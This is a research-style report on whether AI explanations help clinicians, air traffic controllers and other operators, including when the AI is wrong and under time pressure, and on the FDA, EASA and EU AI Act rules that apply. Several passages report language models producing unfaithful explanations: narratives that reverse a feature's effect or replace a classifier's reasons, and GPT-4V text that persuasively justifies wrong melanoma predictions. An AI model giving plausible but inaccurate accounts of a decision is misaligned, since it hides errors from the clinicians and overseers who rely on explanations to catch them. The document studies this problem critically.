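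These results don't show whether clinicians understood the explanations or were merely persuaded by them. In the blood-product experiment, the clinical interpretation raised acceptance by about as much as the SHAP chart had. It may have told clinicians something true and relevant about the patient, or it may have persuaded them by sounding like a colleague. Researchers could test this by giving some participants an equally fluent interpretation built from another patient's SHAP values. If acceptance rose just as much, the wording would explain the increase. To test understanding, they could ask clinicians to predict the AI's advice after a change to the case, with and without the interpretation.

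So far, there is much stronger evidence that translating SHAP values into prose persuades clinicians than that it teaches them how the model works. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes narratives that language models write from SHAP values as trust heuristics rather than decision aids. The trade publication DHInsights reports that explanations written by a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic accuracy over the AI's prediction alone, but the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better. If this held for translated SHAP values, it would be useful, because a doctor who knows when to doubt a diagnosis can order another test.

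Translating SHAP values into prose can also introduce errors. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) compared language models' accounts of credit decisions with the underlying SHAP values. Every model stated at least 90% of the feature values correctly on every dataset, but the models were less accurate about the direction of a feature's effect. In 86% of these direction errors, the text presented a feature that had counted in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal. For example, having no checking account sounds bad but had helped some applicants. One language model also listed checking-account status first regardless of its SHAP rank.

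The language models were replacing the classifier's reasons with more plausible ones. In medicine, that would remove one of the main uses of an explanation, which is to help doctors notice a model's errors. If a sepsis model had wrongly learned to treat a high fever as reassuring, a SHAP chart would show fever lowering the risk, and an alert doctor might notice, but a narrative that listed the fever as a reason for concern would hide the error.

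A clinical narrative can mention every important feature and still reverse the direction of one feature's contribution, and common quality scores could miss this error. In *NEURON* (2026), narratives mentioned features that accounted for 94% of the total SHAP attribution, and scored 0.79 for sense-making, compared with 0.27 for the SHAP values alone.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) checks the text automatically. One language model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from a draft, and the program compares them with the original SHAP table. If they differ, another step generates corrections for the writer. The extraction can also be wrong, and a faulty draft needs at least four steps: writing, extraction, feedback and rewriting. If each step took 1.5 seconds, the upper limit reported for the language model in the earlier network gateway, the reader would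 wait six seconds for the text. Reading an 80-word narrative at four words a second would take another 20 seconds, slightly longer than the Pavia clinicians spent on a SHAP chart.

The fixed phrases suggested earlier for the heart monitor avoid most of these problems, because a program copies the direction, rank and value from the SHAP output. They can also state the comparison and rule out the worst misreading: "Low haemoglobin raised the predicted risk, compared with the average patient. This is not a treatment recommendation." A clinician could read those 17 words in about four seconds.

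## Whether explanations help clinicians when the AI is wrong

A doctor can understand an explanation, like it and still follow bad advice. To find out whether explanations make decisions safer, researchers have to compare people who get the AI's advice with an explanation and people who get the same advice without one. They also have to analyze the results for correct and incorrect advice separately, because an explanation that only makes people follow the AI more often will help when the advice is right and cause overreliance when it is wrong.

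Few medical studies measure whether explanations help clinicians when the AI is wrong. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* found 33 studies that explicitly measured whether clinicians understood the explanations, and 25 of them reported a benefit. Only six explicitly measured safety. Two of those found a benefit, two found harm, one found mixed effects and one found no effect.

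### A higher average and more harm

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 people without medical training. Each person judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole, both with and without the AI's prediction. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two.

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. One showed only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The others added a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same label as the prediction, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed after people saw the AI's prediction.

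| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The text produced both the largest average gain and the largest loss when the AI was wrong. Both are possible because, out of 1,200 decisions, 1,000 come with correct advice and 200 with incorrect advice.

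| Correct decisions, per 1,200 | Prediction and confidence | Language-model text |
|---|---|---|
| Gained when the AI was right | 86 | 134 |
| Lost when the AI was wrong | 29 | 42 |
| Net gain | 57 | 92 |

The text has the largest net gain, but it also loses 13 more correct decisions among the 200 made with wrong advice. This extra loss was statistically significant (p = 0.035), while the displays did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. The evidence that the text does harm when the AI is wrong is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is the best display on average.

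The trade-off depends on how often the AI is wrong and how harmful the mistakes are. If the same effects held at other error rates, the text would lower average accuracy once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. Compared with the bare prediction, the text adds 48 correct decisions and removes 13, so it does more harm than good only if losing a correct decision does at least 3.7 times as much harm as gaining one does good. That could easily be true here, because a missed melanoma can kill, while most of the AI's benefit came from people recognising harmless moles.

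The text misled people because GPT-4V wrote it to fit the prediction, right or wrong. In one case the AI mistook an abnormal but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". GPT-4V rarely invented such signs, but it cited features that were ambiguous or only partly present, and a lay person can't tell how little they prove. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. Xu and colleagues note that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious text might mislead fewer people.

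### Physicians with few correct answers to lose

Xu and colleagues also randomly assigned the same four displays to 153 primary care physicians. These physicians had a much harder task, which was to name up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases. With it, their accuracy rose by an average of 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points when they saw only the prediction and confidence, and 17.7 when they also saw the text, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.268). When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed with any display, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them.

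The accuracy figures only weakly support that conclusion. The physicians received wrong advice about 380 times. If 11.5% of their own diagnoses were right in those cases, only about 44 could have changed from right to wrong, or 11 per display. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would also have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate.

A comparison with 320 medical students is more informative, because the students did the same task as the physicians. A larger share of the students were "deferential", meaning they gave correct answers only when the AI was right. This fits the idea that expertise helps people resist bad advice. However, a student who knew too little to diagnose the cases the AI got wrong would also count as deferential, even without following the AI. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the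 research written after it was published in *Nature Medicine*, describes the effect of persuasive explanations as fading sharply, but not completely, with clinical training.

The text did have one benefit for the physicians, whose confidence tracked their accuracy better with it (a correlation of 0.49) than when they worked without the AI (0.08). This could help a physician decide when to ask for a second opinion. But for lay people, the text made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

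### Ten clinicians estimate a fetus's age

Averages for a profession can hide large differences between its members. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images of the head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, but here they had to judge by eye, which is not part of their training. They assessed 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart.

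1. They estimated the age alone.
2. They also saw the model's estimate, usually a range of about two weeks.
3. They also saw an explanation, which used heatmaps and boxes to match parts of the image with parts of earlier images of known age.

The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days in the first stage to 15.7 in the second (p = 0.008) and 14.3 in the third (p = 0.6). The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates.

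Everyone completed the stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the small improvement at the end. The 95% confidence interval calculated from the ten individual changes runs from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. Ten people are too few to rule out either a useful benefit from the explanations or a small harm.

Six clinicians' errors fell when they saw the explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four clinicians' errors rose, by up to 4.6 days. One clinician's estimates were within the model's range 49% of the time before the explanations and 98% afterwards, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another clinician's estimates went from being within the range 97% of the time to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

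Nicolson and colleagues found that nothing they recorded beforehand, including clinicians' age, experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit from the explanations. However, clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to be the ones who improved (r = −0.74 between perceived helpfulness and change in error). A hospital could therefore let each clinician try the explanations on cases with known answers, with enough cases to distinguish a real effect from chance, before deciding whether to leave them switched on.

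Nicolson and colleagues also measured overreliance. They counted clinicians as relying on the model if they moved towards its estimate, and as overrelying if they did so when the model was further from the truth than their own first estimate. A change can therefore count as overreliance even if it makes the clinician more accurate. Suppose the fetus is 150 days old, the clinician first estimates 154 and the model estimates 140. Moving to 152 would be overreliance, although it halves the clinician's error.

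By this measure, clinicians who saw the explanations ignored a better estimate from the model about twice as often as they followed a worse one. The model was more accurate than the clinicians, so they had more opportunities to make the first mistake than the second. Nicolson and colleagues report both mistakes as shares of all images, so the figures don't show how often clinicians resisted the model when it was worse than they were.

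### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Language-model explanations seemed to do better in a randomised experiment with 101 US radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had each radiologist diagnose the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

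Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Those who saw the ranked list were 2.5 points more accurate than those who worked alone, but this difference was not significant.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. The next table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. For the ranked list, this means the top diagnosis. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for cases with correct explanations and the second is for cases with incorrect ones.

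| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 90%, 81% | 25%, 31% |
| Ranked list | 65% | 88%, 75% | 63%, 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91%, 94% | 30% (incorrect explanations only) |

The reasoning was much safer than the ranked list but no safer than the plain diagnosis, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the plain diagnosis. The reasoning's 7.2-point advantage over the plain diagnosis came partly from radiologists following correct advice more often and partly from better advice. GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when asked to reason step by step, which could account for up to about 5 of those points.

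Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the advice's quality. The reasoning kept its advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, but it had no significant advantage in the subset of cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. The 30% is also a rough estimate, because the reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis in only four cases.

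The radiologists don't seem to have checked the reasoning very closely. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 91% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94% if the reasoning was wrong. When the top suggestion on the ranked list was wrong, most still followed it, although the correct diagnosis was second on the list in three of those seven cases.

### Faster agreement with chest X-rays

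An earlier experiment, run in 2022, varied the type of explanation and the correctness of the advice independently. Its 220 participants were US physicians, including 132 radiologists, and each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Each physician was randomly assigned to see either boxes around suspicious areas or a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis. Six randomly chosen X-rays came with correct advice and the other two with incorrect advice.

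| Result | Boxes | Typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnosis when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

Some physicians received correct advice and others incorrect advice on the same X-rays, so the difficulty of the cases can't explain the fall in accuracy. For an X-ray showing a dislocated joint between the collarbone and the breastbone, all 75 physicians given boxes and correct advice made the diagnosis, compared with 3 of the 23 given boxes and incorrect advice.

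Boxes clearly improved accuracy when the advice was right. They made no detectable difference when it was wrong, but there were fewer of those cases, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Physicians spent about 17% less time on advice with boxes, after adjustment for other factors. They also agreed with it faster whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that they saved some of that time by checking less. No group received the advice without an explanation, so the results can't show whether either format was better than no explanation.

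The physicians' ratings did not reflect these effects. The type of explanation did not significantly affect how useful they found the advice, and in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, groups given different formats also rated them as similarly helpful.

### What could reveal an error

An explanation can help someone catch a mistake only if it looks different when the AI is wrong. A heatmap may mark the same mole whether the AI calls it harmless or cancerous. In the dermatology experiment, the similar images all had the label the AI predicted, so when it wrongly predicted melanoma, the examples people saw were all melanomas. Showing the closest examples of both diagnoses would at least let people compare them.

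Cited evidence sometimes reveals an AI's mistake. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone. They then saw a language model's answer with passages from medical guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own.

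The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 correct ones. The table covers the cases in which either the physician or the model was right at first, but not both.

| Physician's decision | No passage seemed to support the model | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's correct answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Kept their own correct answer when the model was wrong | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

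Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when the passages seemed irrelevant. But almost half of the wrong answers in the table came with a passage that seemed to support them, and in those cases physicians gave up their correct answer about two-thirds of the time. This mistake is easy to make because a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without proving the answer.

These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not control which passages seemed supportive. Physicians who already doubted their own answers may have been more likely to find the passages supportive. No group saw the model's answers without passages, so the experiment also doesn't show whether the passages did more good than harm.

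An explanation can also look wrong when the prediction is right. One sonographer complained that the boxes sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the front, although the test image was in a different position. The model was much more accurate than the clinicians, even though this complaint seems a good reason for doubt.

Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and its explanation looks odd in 60% of the wrong cases and 20% of the correct ones. A clinician who rejected every prediction with an odd explanation would reject 12 wrong predictions and 16 correct ones. Taking another measurement would usually be better, if there is time.

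Expertise should help people judge whether an explanation makes medical sense. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists rated correct advice as much more useful than incorrect advice, while other physicians saw a smaller difference. But experts don't always check carefully, since the radiologists who were given correct diagnoses with faulty reasoning accepted them. The dermatology experiments don't show how much expertise matters, because the lay people and the physicians did different tasks.

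### No alarm and no deadline

None of these participants had a time limit. The step-by-step advice given to radiologists averaged 189 words, which would take about 47 seconds to read at four words a second, almost twice the wearable defibrillator's 25 seconds. The plain diagnosis averaged 63 words, or about 16 seconds. The sonographers averaged 17.2 seconds per image with the model's estimate and 19.6 with the explanation.

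Participants in the experiments also received advice on every case, and most of it was correct. When a monitor advises staff only through alarms, most of its advice may be wrong. The experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether an explanation would help staff recognise the few alarms that are real.

An alarm also shows people the AI's output before they have formed their own opinion. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of this order by showing some participants the AI's advice first and asking others to decide before they saw it. Final accuracy was about the same, but among physicians who received language-model text, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first.

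Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This isn't fully possible with a monitor, because clinicians learn from the alarm that the AI has detected a problem. The monitor could still show a nurse the raw heart trace first and hold back the suggested diagnosis for a few seconds, if the deadline allows.

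## Operators under time pressure: experiments and rules

Air traffic controllers, pilots and plant operators often face the kind of deadlines that the clinical experiments lacked. Experiments that give trained operators both AI explanations and a strict time limit seem to be rare. The closest ones study only part of this combination, such as controllers' workload when they receive an explanation, or people's reactions to an AI's cue within about two seconds.

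### Controllers and a map of possible routes

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested 21 people at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. Eleven were experts with an average of 15 years' operational experience, most of them now instructors. The other ten were unlicensed students near the end of their training. Their task was to resolve conflicts, in which aircraft are on course to pass too close to one another.

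A genetic algorithm proposed each solution. It scores possible routes by how long any conflict lasts, how far the aircraft fly and how many turns they make, then repeatedly mixes and alters mostly the best ones. The experiment compared two displays of the result. The plain display gave the new routes, the orders for each aircraft in sequence and the smallest distance between aircraft. The other added a heatmap of the routes the algorithm had explored, both good and bad. In one example, the heatmap showed that one aircraft could stay on course or turn left, while two others had to turn left.

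This heatmap shows the available choices, whereas the ones on skin photographs mark what influenced a prediction. A controller could therefore use it to find another safe route without knowing anything about the algorithm.

Brain-activity recordings indicated a lower mental workload with the heatmap, and participants were more willing to use the system. Both results held for experts and students. This is encouraging, because an extra display could easily have added work. But the heatmap may have reduced effort either by making the solution easier to check or by leading controllers to check it less. Showing them some unsafe proposals would help to distinguish these explanations.

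However, the students reported a greater effect of the AI on their work than the experts did, so an experiment with students alone might misrepresent how experienced controllers see such a tool.

Controllers can also use an explanation to find a fault in an AI agent. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers commented aloud as they watched two AI agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated traffic. The display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant. Hawk had marked an aircraft because a faster one was behind it, but the controllers pointed out that the faster one was gaining at only 12 knots, or one nautical mile every five minutes. They concluded that Hawk was too cautious. Because the controllers were observing rather than directing traffic, the study supports using explanations in testing but does not show that explanations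 help in an emergency.

### Two seconds to respond

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) describes an experiment with a real deadline, but in which the AI gave no explanations. Participants saw a landscape from a virtual drone and had to press a button in response to a marker, which turned white after two seconds and vanished half a second later. An AI coloured the marker red to indicate a target. In one condition it did this at once with 78% accuracy, and in the other it took about 0.9–1.6 seconds longer but was 90% accurate.

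The slower AI therefore left 0.9–1.6 seconds before the marker vanished. At four words a second, that is enough time to read about four to six words, but leaves no time to press the button. Delaying an alarm to include an explanation involves the same trade-off between better information and more time. A designer can avoid it by having the system act first and explain afterwards, as with Tolay's firewall.

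Operators also need time to read an explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how long people took to make a second decision after they saw an AI's suggestion. They took 1.9 times as long when the important features were highlighted as when they saw the suggestion alone, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart of feature importance and 4.0 times as long with a text description. They took about half as long when the AI's suggestion matched their first decision as when it didn't.

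If the same ratios applied to the 2.88-second median response in the watch experiment by Hup and colleagues, people would need 5.5 seconds with highlighting, 9.2 with a bar chart and 11.5 with text. These are rough estimates, because cancelling a test alarm is simpler than judging advice. People would probably hurry under a deadline, but they would then take in less of the explanation.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) reports that participants took 3.55 minutes per scenario with explanations and 3.68 without, and concludes that explanations add no processing time. That conclusion is too strong to apply to alarms. The times included watching a video and writing a description, and their standard deviations were about three minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed an extra ten seconds of reading.

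In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), supervisors of a ship's automatic collision avoidance reported a higher workload when they received explanations comparing the proposed manoeuvre with alternatives. One participant expected the explanations to shorten reaction times when several ships were involved, but this was an opinion rather than a measured result.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) summarises an experiment on nuclear plant emergencies that gives better figures on speed and accuracy. After training and a qualification test, 32 graduate students stood in for new operators. A support system helped them identify abnormal operating procedures, reducing both errors and decision time by 25% and raising decision accuracy by 18%. In the summary, these gains come from the support system as a whole, not from explanations of a model's output,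 so they are better evidence for clear advice than for explanations.

### A ten-second alarm under aviation guidance

Suppose an alarm leaves ten seconds to act. Reading twenty words takes five seconds and pressing a button about 2.9, which leaves 2.1 seconds. Computing SHAP values on a chip like the heart monitor's might take 0.3–1.4 seconds, which would leave the operator 0.7–1.8 seconds to decide whether the reasons made sense.

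In a European cockpit or control tower, this alarm would come under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Cartocci and colleagues quote the agency's definition of explainability, which requires information that is understandable, reliable and relevant to how the AI produces its results, with an "appropriate level of detail" and "appropriate timing". The definition sets no limit in seconds, so a developer has to work out what timing is appropriate for each task.

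In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds that the explanation should fit the safety and operational context. It warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask how a system handles alerts, explanations, override and training, and whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

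A full SHAP chart would probably take too long for the ten-second alarm. A developer could show a few words during the alarm and the details afterwards. But if the pilot can't judge the alarm in that time, the developer shouldn't count the pilot as a safeguard against a wrong one. EASA wants more evidence of a system's safety as the risk and people's reliance on it increase, so an alarm that nobody has time to check needs stronger evidence that it is right.

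This guidance is still developing. In March 2024, EASA published the second issue of its Concept Paper, which covers AI that assists people or works with them. It proposed a third issue on 3 June 2026. According to EASA (2026), it also covers advanced automation, where the user may be remote or absent, and was open for comment until 12 August. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a separate rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply this general framework to each area of aviation. EASA's September paper still presented both the third issue and NPA 2025-07 as proposals.

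### The same alarm under US medical guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approaches explanations indirectly. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance on which software the agency regulates as a medical device. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued on 6 January. Under US law, decision-support software is exempt only if it meets all of these conditions:

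- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an ECG trace.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and doesn't replace the professional's judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA recommends meeting the condition on independent review with a plain-language account of the software's purpose, its inputs, how the developers built and tested the algorithm, and the data they used. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected values, and put the most important information first to avoid overload. A SHAP chart could help with the facts about the patient, but it couldn't show whether the training data included similar patients or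 how well the software performed in clinical studies.

The ten-second alarm fails this condition no matter how good its explanation is. The FDA doesn't accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions allows independent review, because the professional is unlikely to have time for it. The agency also argues that urgency makes people more likely to rely too heavily on automated suggestions. An alarm based on an ECG would also fail the condition on signals, and one that advises the patient instead of a professional would also count as a device.

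An alarm that fails these conditions can still be legal, but it is subject to the FDA's rules for medical devices, which are covered in other documents. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid regulation by computing SHAP values faster.

It remains unclear what counts as "time-critical." Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA moved the restriction from one condition to another in 2026 but kept broadly the same approach and did not define the term. One of the FDA's examples suggests that the limit is far above ten seconds. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against certain software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, but it does regulate similar software that predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

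### The EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, or because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the laws listed in Annex I, which include those on medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops a system its provider, and an organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, a deployer.

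Three articles of the EU AI Act deal with explanations. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state its accuracy, its foreseeable risks and the hardware it needs. "Where applicable", they must also describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

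The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people responsible for human oversight be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which allows different solutions in a laboratory and an ambulance.

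The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people affected by certain AI-assisted decisions the right to an explanation. The right applies when a deployer uses the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. If they ask, the deployer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, lists the exceptions, which are safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

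The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, changed the timetable:

| Provision | Systems covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14 | High-risk products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | High-risk uses in Annex III, with the exceptions above | 2 August 2026 |

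As of December 2026, Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act don't yet apply to any system. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. It also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation. It is unclear whether anybody can use that right before the classification rules apply.

Many devices will stay outside Articles 13 and 14 for longer. If a manufacturer sells the first unit of a wearable monitor before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. If regulators treated a new explanation feature as a significant change, this rule could discourage manufacturers from adding one to an old device.

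Machinery and aviation are covered by separate rules. The Commission must add requirements similar to the AI Act's to the EU's machinery rules by 2 August 2028, and must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (Reed Smith, 2026), another law firm analysis, confirms that medical devices remain under the high-risk rules.

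Suppose the ten-second alarm comes from a bedside monitor that counts as a high-risk medical device. Once Article 13 applies, the hospital must receive information about the monitor's accuracy and limits before anyone uses it. Under Article 14, a nurse must be able to interpret the alarm and override it. A clear label, training and a cancel button might be enough, since Article 14 lists interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account. A risk score of 0.83 with no explanation probably would not be enough, because the nurse would have no time to find out what it meant.

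Article 86 would give the patient no right to an explanation, because the monitor counts as high-risk as a medical device, not as a use listed in Annex III. Even where the right exists, the explanation can come after the decision and does not have to list feature attributions. For example, a deployer might explain that an AI's alert prompted a review and that a staff member then decided on other grounds.

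None of these three articles requires SHAP, counterfactuals or computation on the device, and neither do the FDA's recommendations for independent review or EASA's definition. A developer could compute explanations in the cloud if they arrived reliably and in time.

### What to show and what to keep

Air traffic controllers seem to want explanations most when they have time to read them. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025) considered 11 operational goals and found a clear need for explanations when controllers document decisions or prepare reports. Controllers were less likely to seek an explanation when the AI's advice matched their own plan. These findings are preliminary, but they suggest that much of the demand is for a record rather than for help during an emergency.

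A record for investigators has to show why the model raised the alarm and what the operator knew. An explanation recomputed later from saved inputs may differ from the one on the screen, especially if the device used a fast estimate. The device should therefore also save the message it displayed and the time it appeared. Otherwise, an investigator might blame a nurse for ignoring a loose-electrode warning that appeared only after twelve seconds.

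This takes little storage. For the heart monitor, 40 features at four bytes each and a 100-byte message come to 260 bytes per alarm, or 260 KB for a thousand alarms. Recording the raw signal would take more. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret a system's logs. No one could reconstruct the reasons for an alarm from a log that contained only the time and the risk score.

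### Should an emergency system explain itself at all?

There is a good argument for leaving explanations out of emergencies. An operator with ten seconds to act needs to know what to do, and practice can make the response almost automatic. Airliners have a collision-avoidance system that gives spoken commands such as "Climb", which pilots train to obey at once. The nuclear experiment also suggests help with choosing a procedure can make people faster and more accurate.

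Storath (2022) reports early findings from a study of AI that helps pilots decide where to divert an aircraft. The pilots wanted a guarantee that the system was trustworthy and refused to work out how far to trust it "in the moment of emergency". On this view, developers and regulators should establish before the flight whether the system is reliable, and training should teach pilots when to follow it.

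Most AI systems, however, offer no such guarantee. An operator trained to obey alarms will also obey false ones, and an explanation might reveal the mistake. How much this matters depends on how many alarms are false. Suppose an explanation lets operators catch 60% of false alarms but makes them act too late in 5% of real emergencies. The table applies these invented rates to 1,000 alarms.

| Alarms | Needless actions avoided | Real emergencies handled too late |
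|---|---|---|
| 900 real, 100 false | 60 | 45 |
| 100 real, 900 false | 540 | 5 |

When most alarms are real, the explanation is worthwhile only if acting too late is less than 1.3 times as bad as acting needlessly, but when most are false, it is worthwhile even if acting too late is 100 times as bad. The case for obeying an alarm immediately is therefore much stronger for a reliable collision warning than for a wearable defibrillator that produces thousands of false alarms.

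The 60% figure is probably optimistic, though, because clinicians often accepted wrong advice that came with an explanation, even when they had no deadline. An explanation that made false alarms more convincing would be worse on both counts.

A very short reason could avoid much of the delay. "Electrode loose" takes half a second to read and names something the wearer can check. A list of SHAP values takes far longer to read and may not identify anything that anyone can check in time. The device could give the instruction first, then the reason, so a trained person can act before reading the reason.

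Longer explanations fit better into training, where people can learn from them which alarms to doubt. Controllers who had seen Hawk flag harmless aircraft would know to expect that mistake and could practise responding to it.

Many emergencies also last longer than ten seconds. When pilots may have to divert, a system may have time to point out worsening weather or a closed runway before they must choose an airport. The pilots in Storath's study preferred this kind of unobtrusive help to a ranked list of airports at the moment of decision. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) likewise attributes inappropriate reliance partly to systems that deliver a finished recommendation and ignore the rest of the decision process. Pilots who have followed the situation as it developed need less explanation when they decide.
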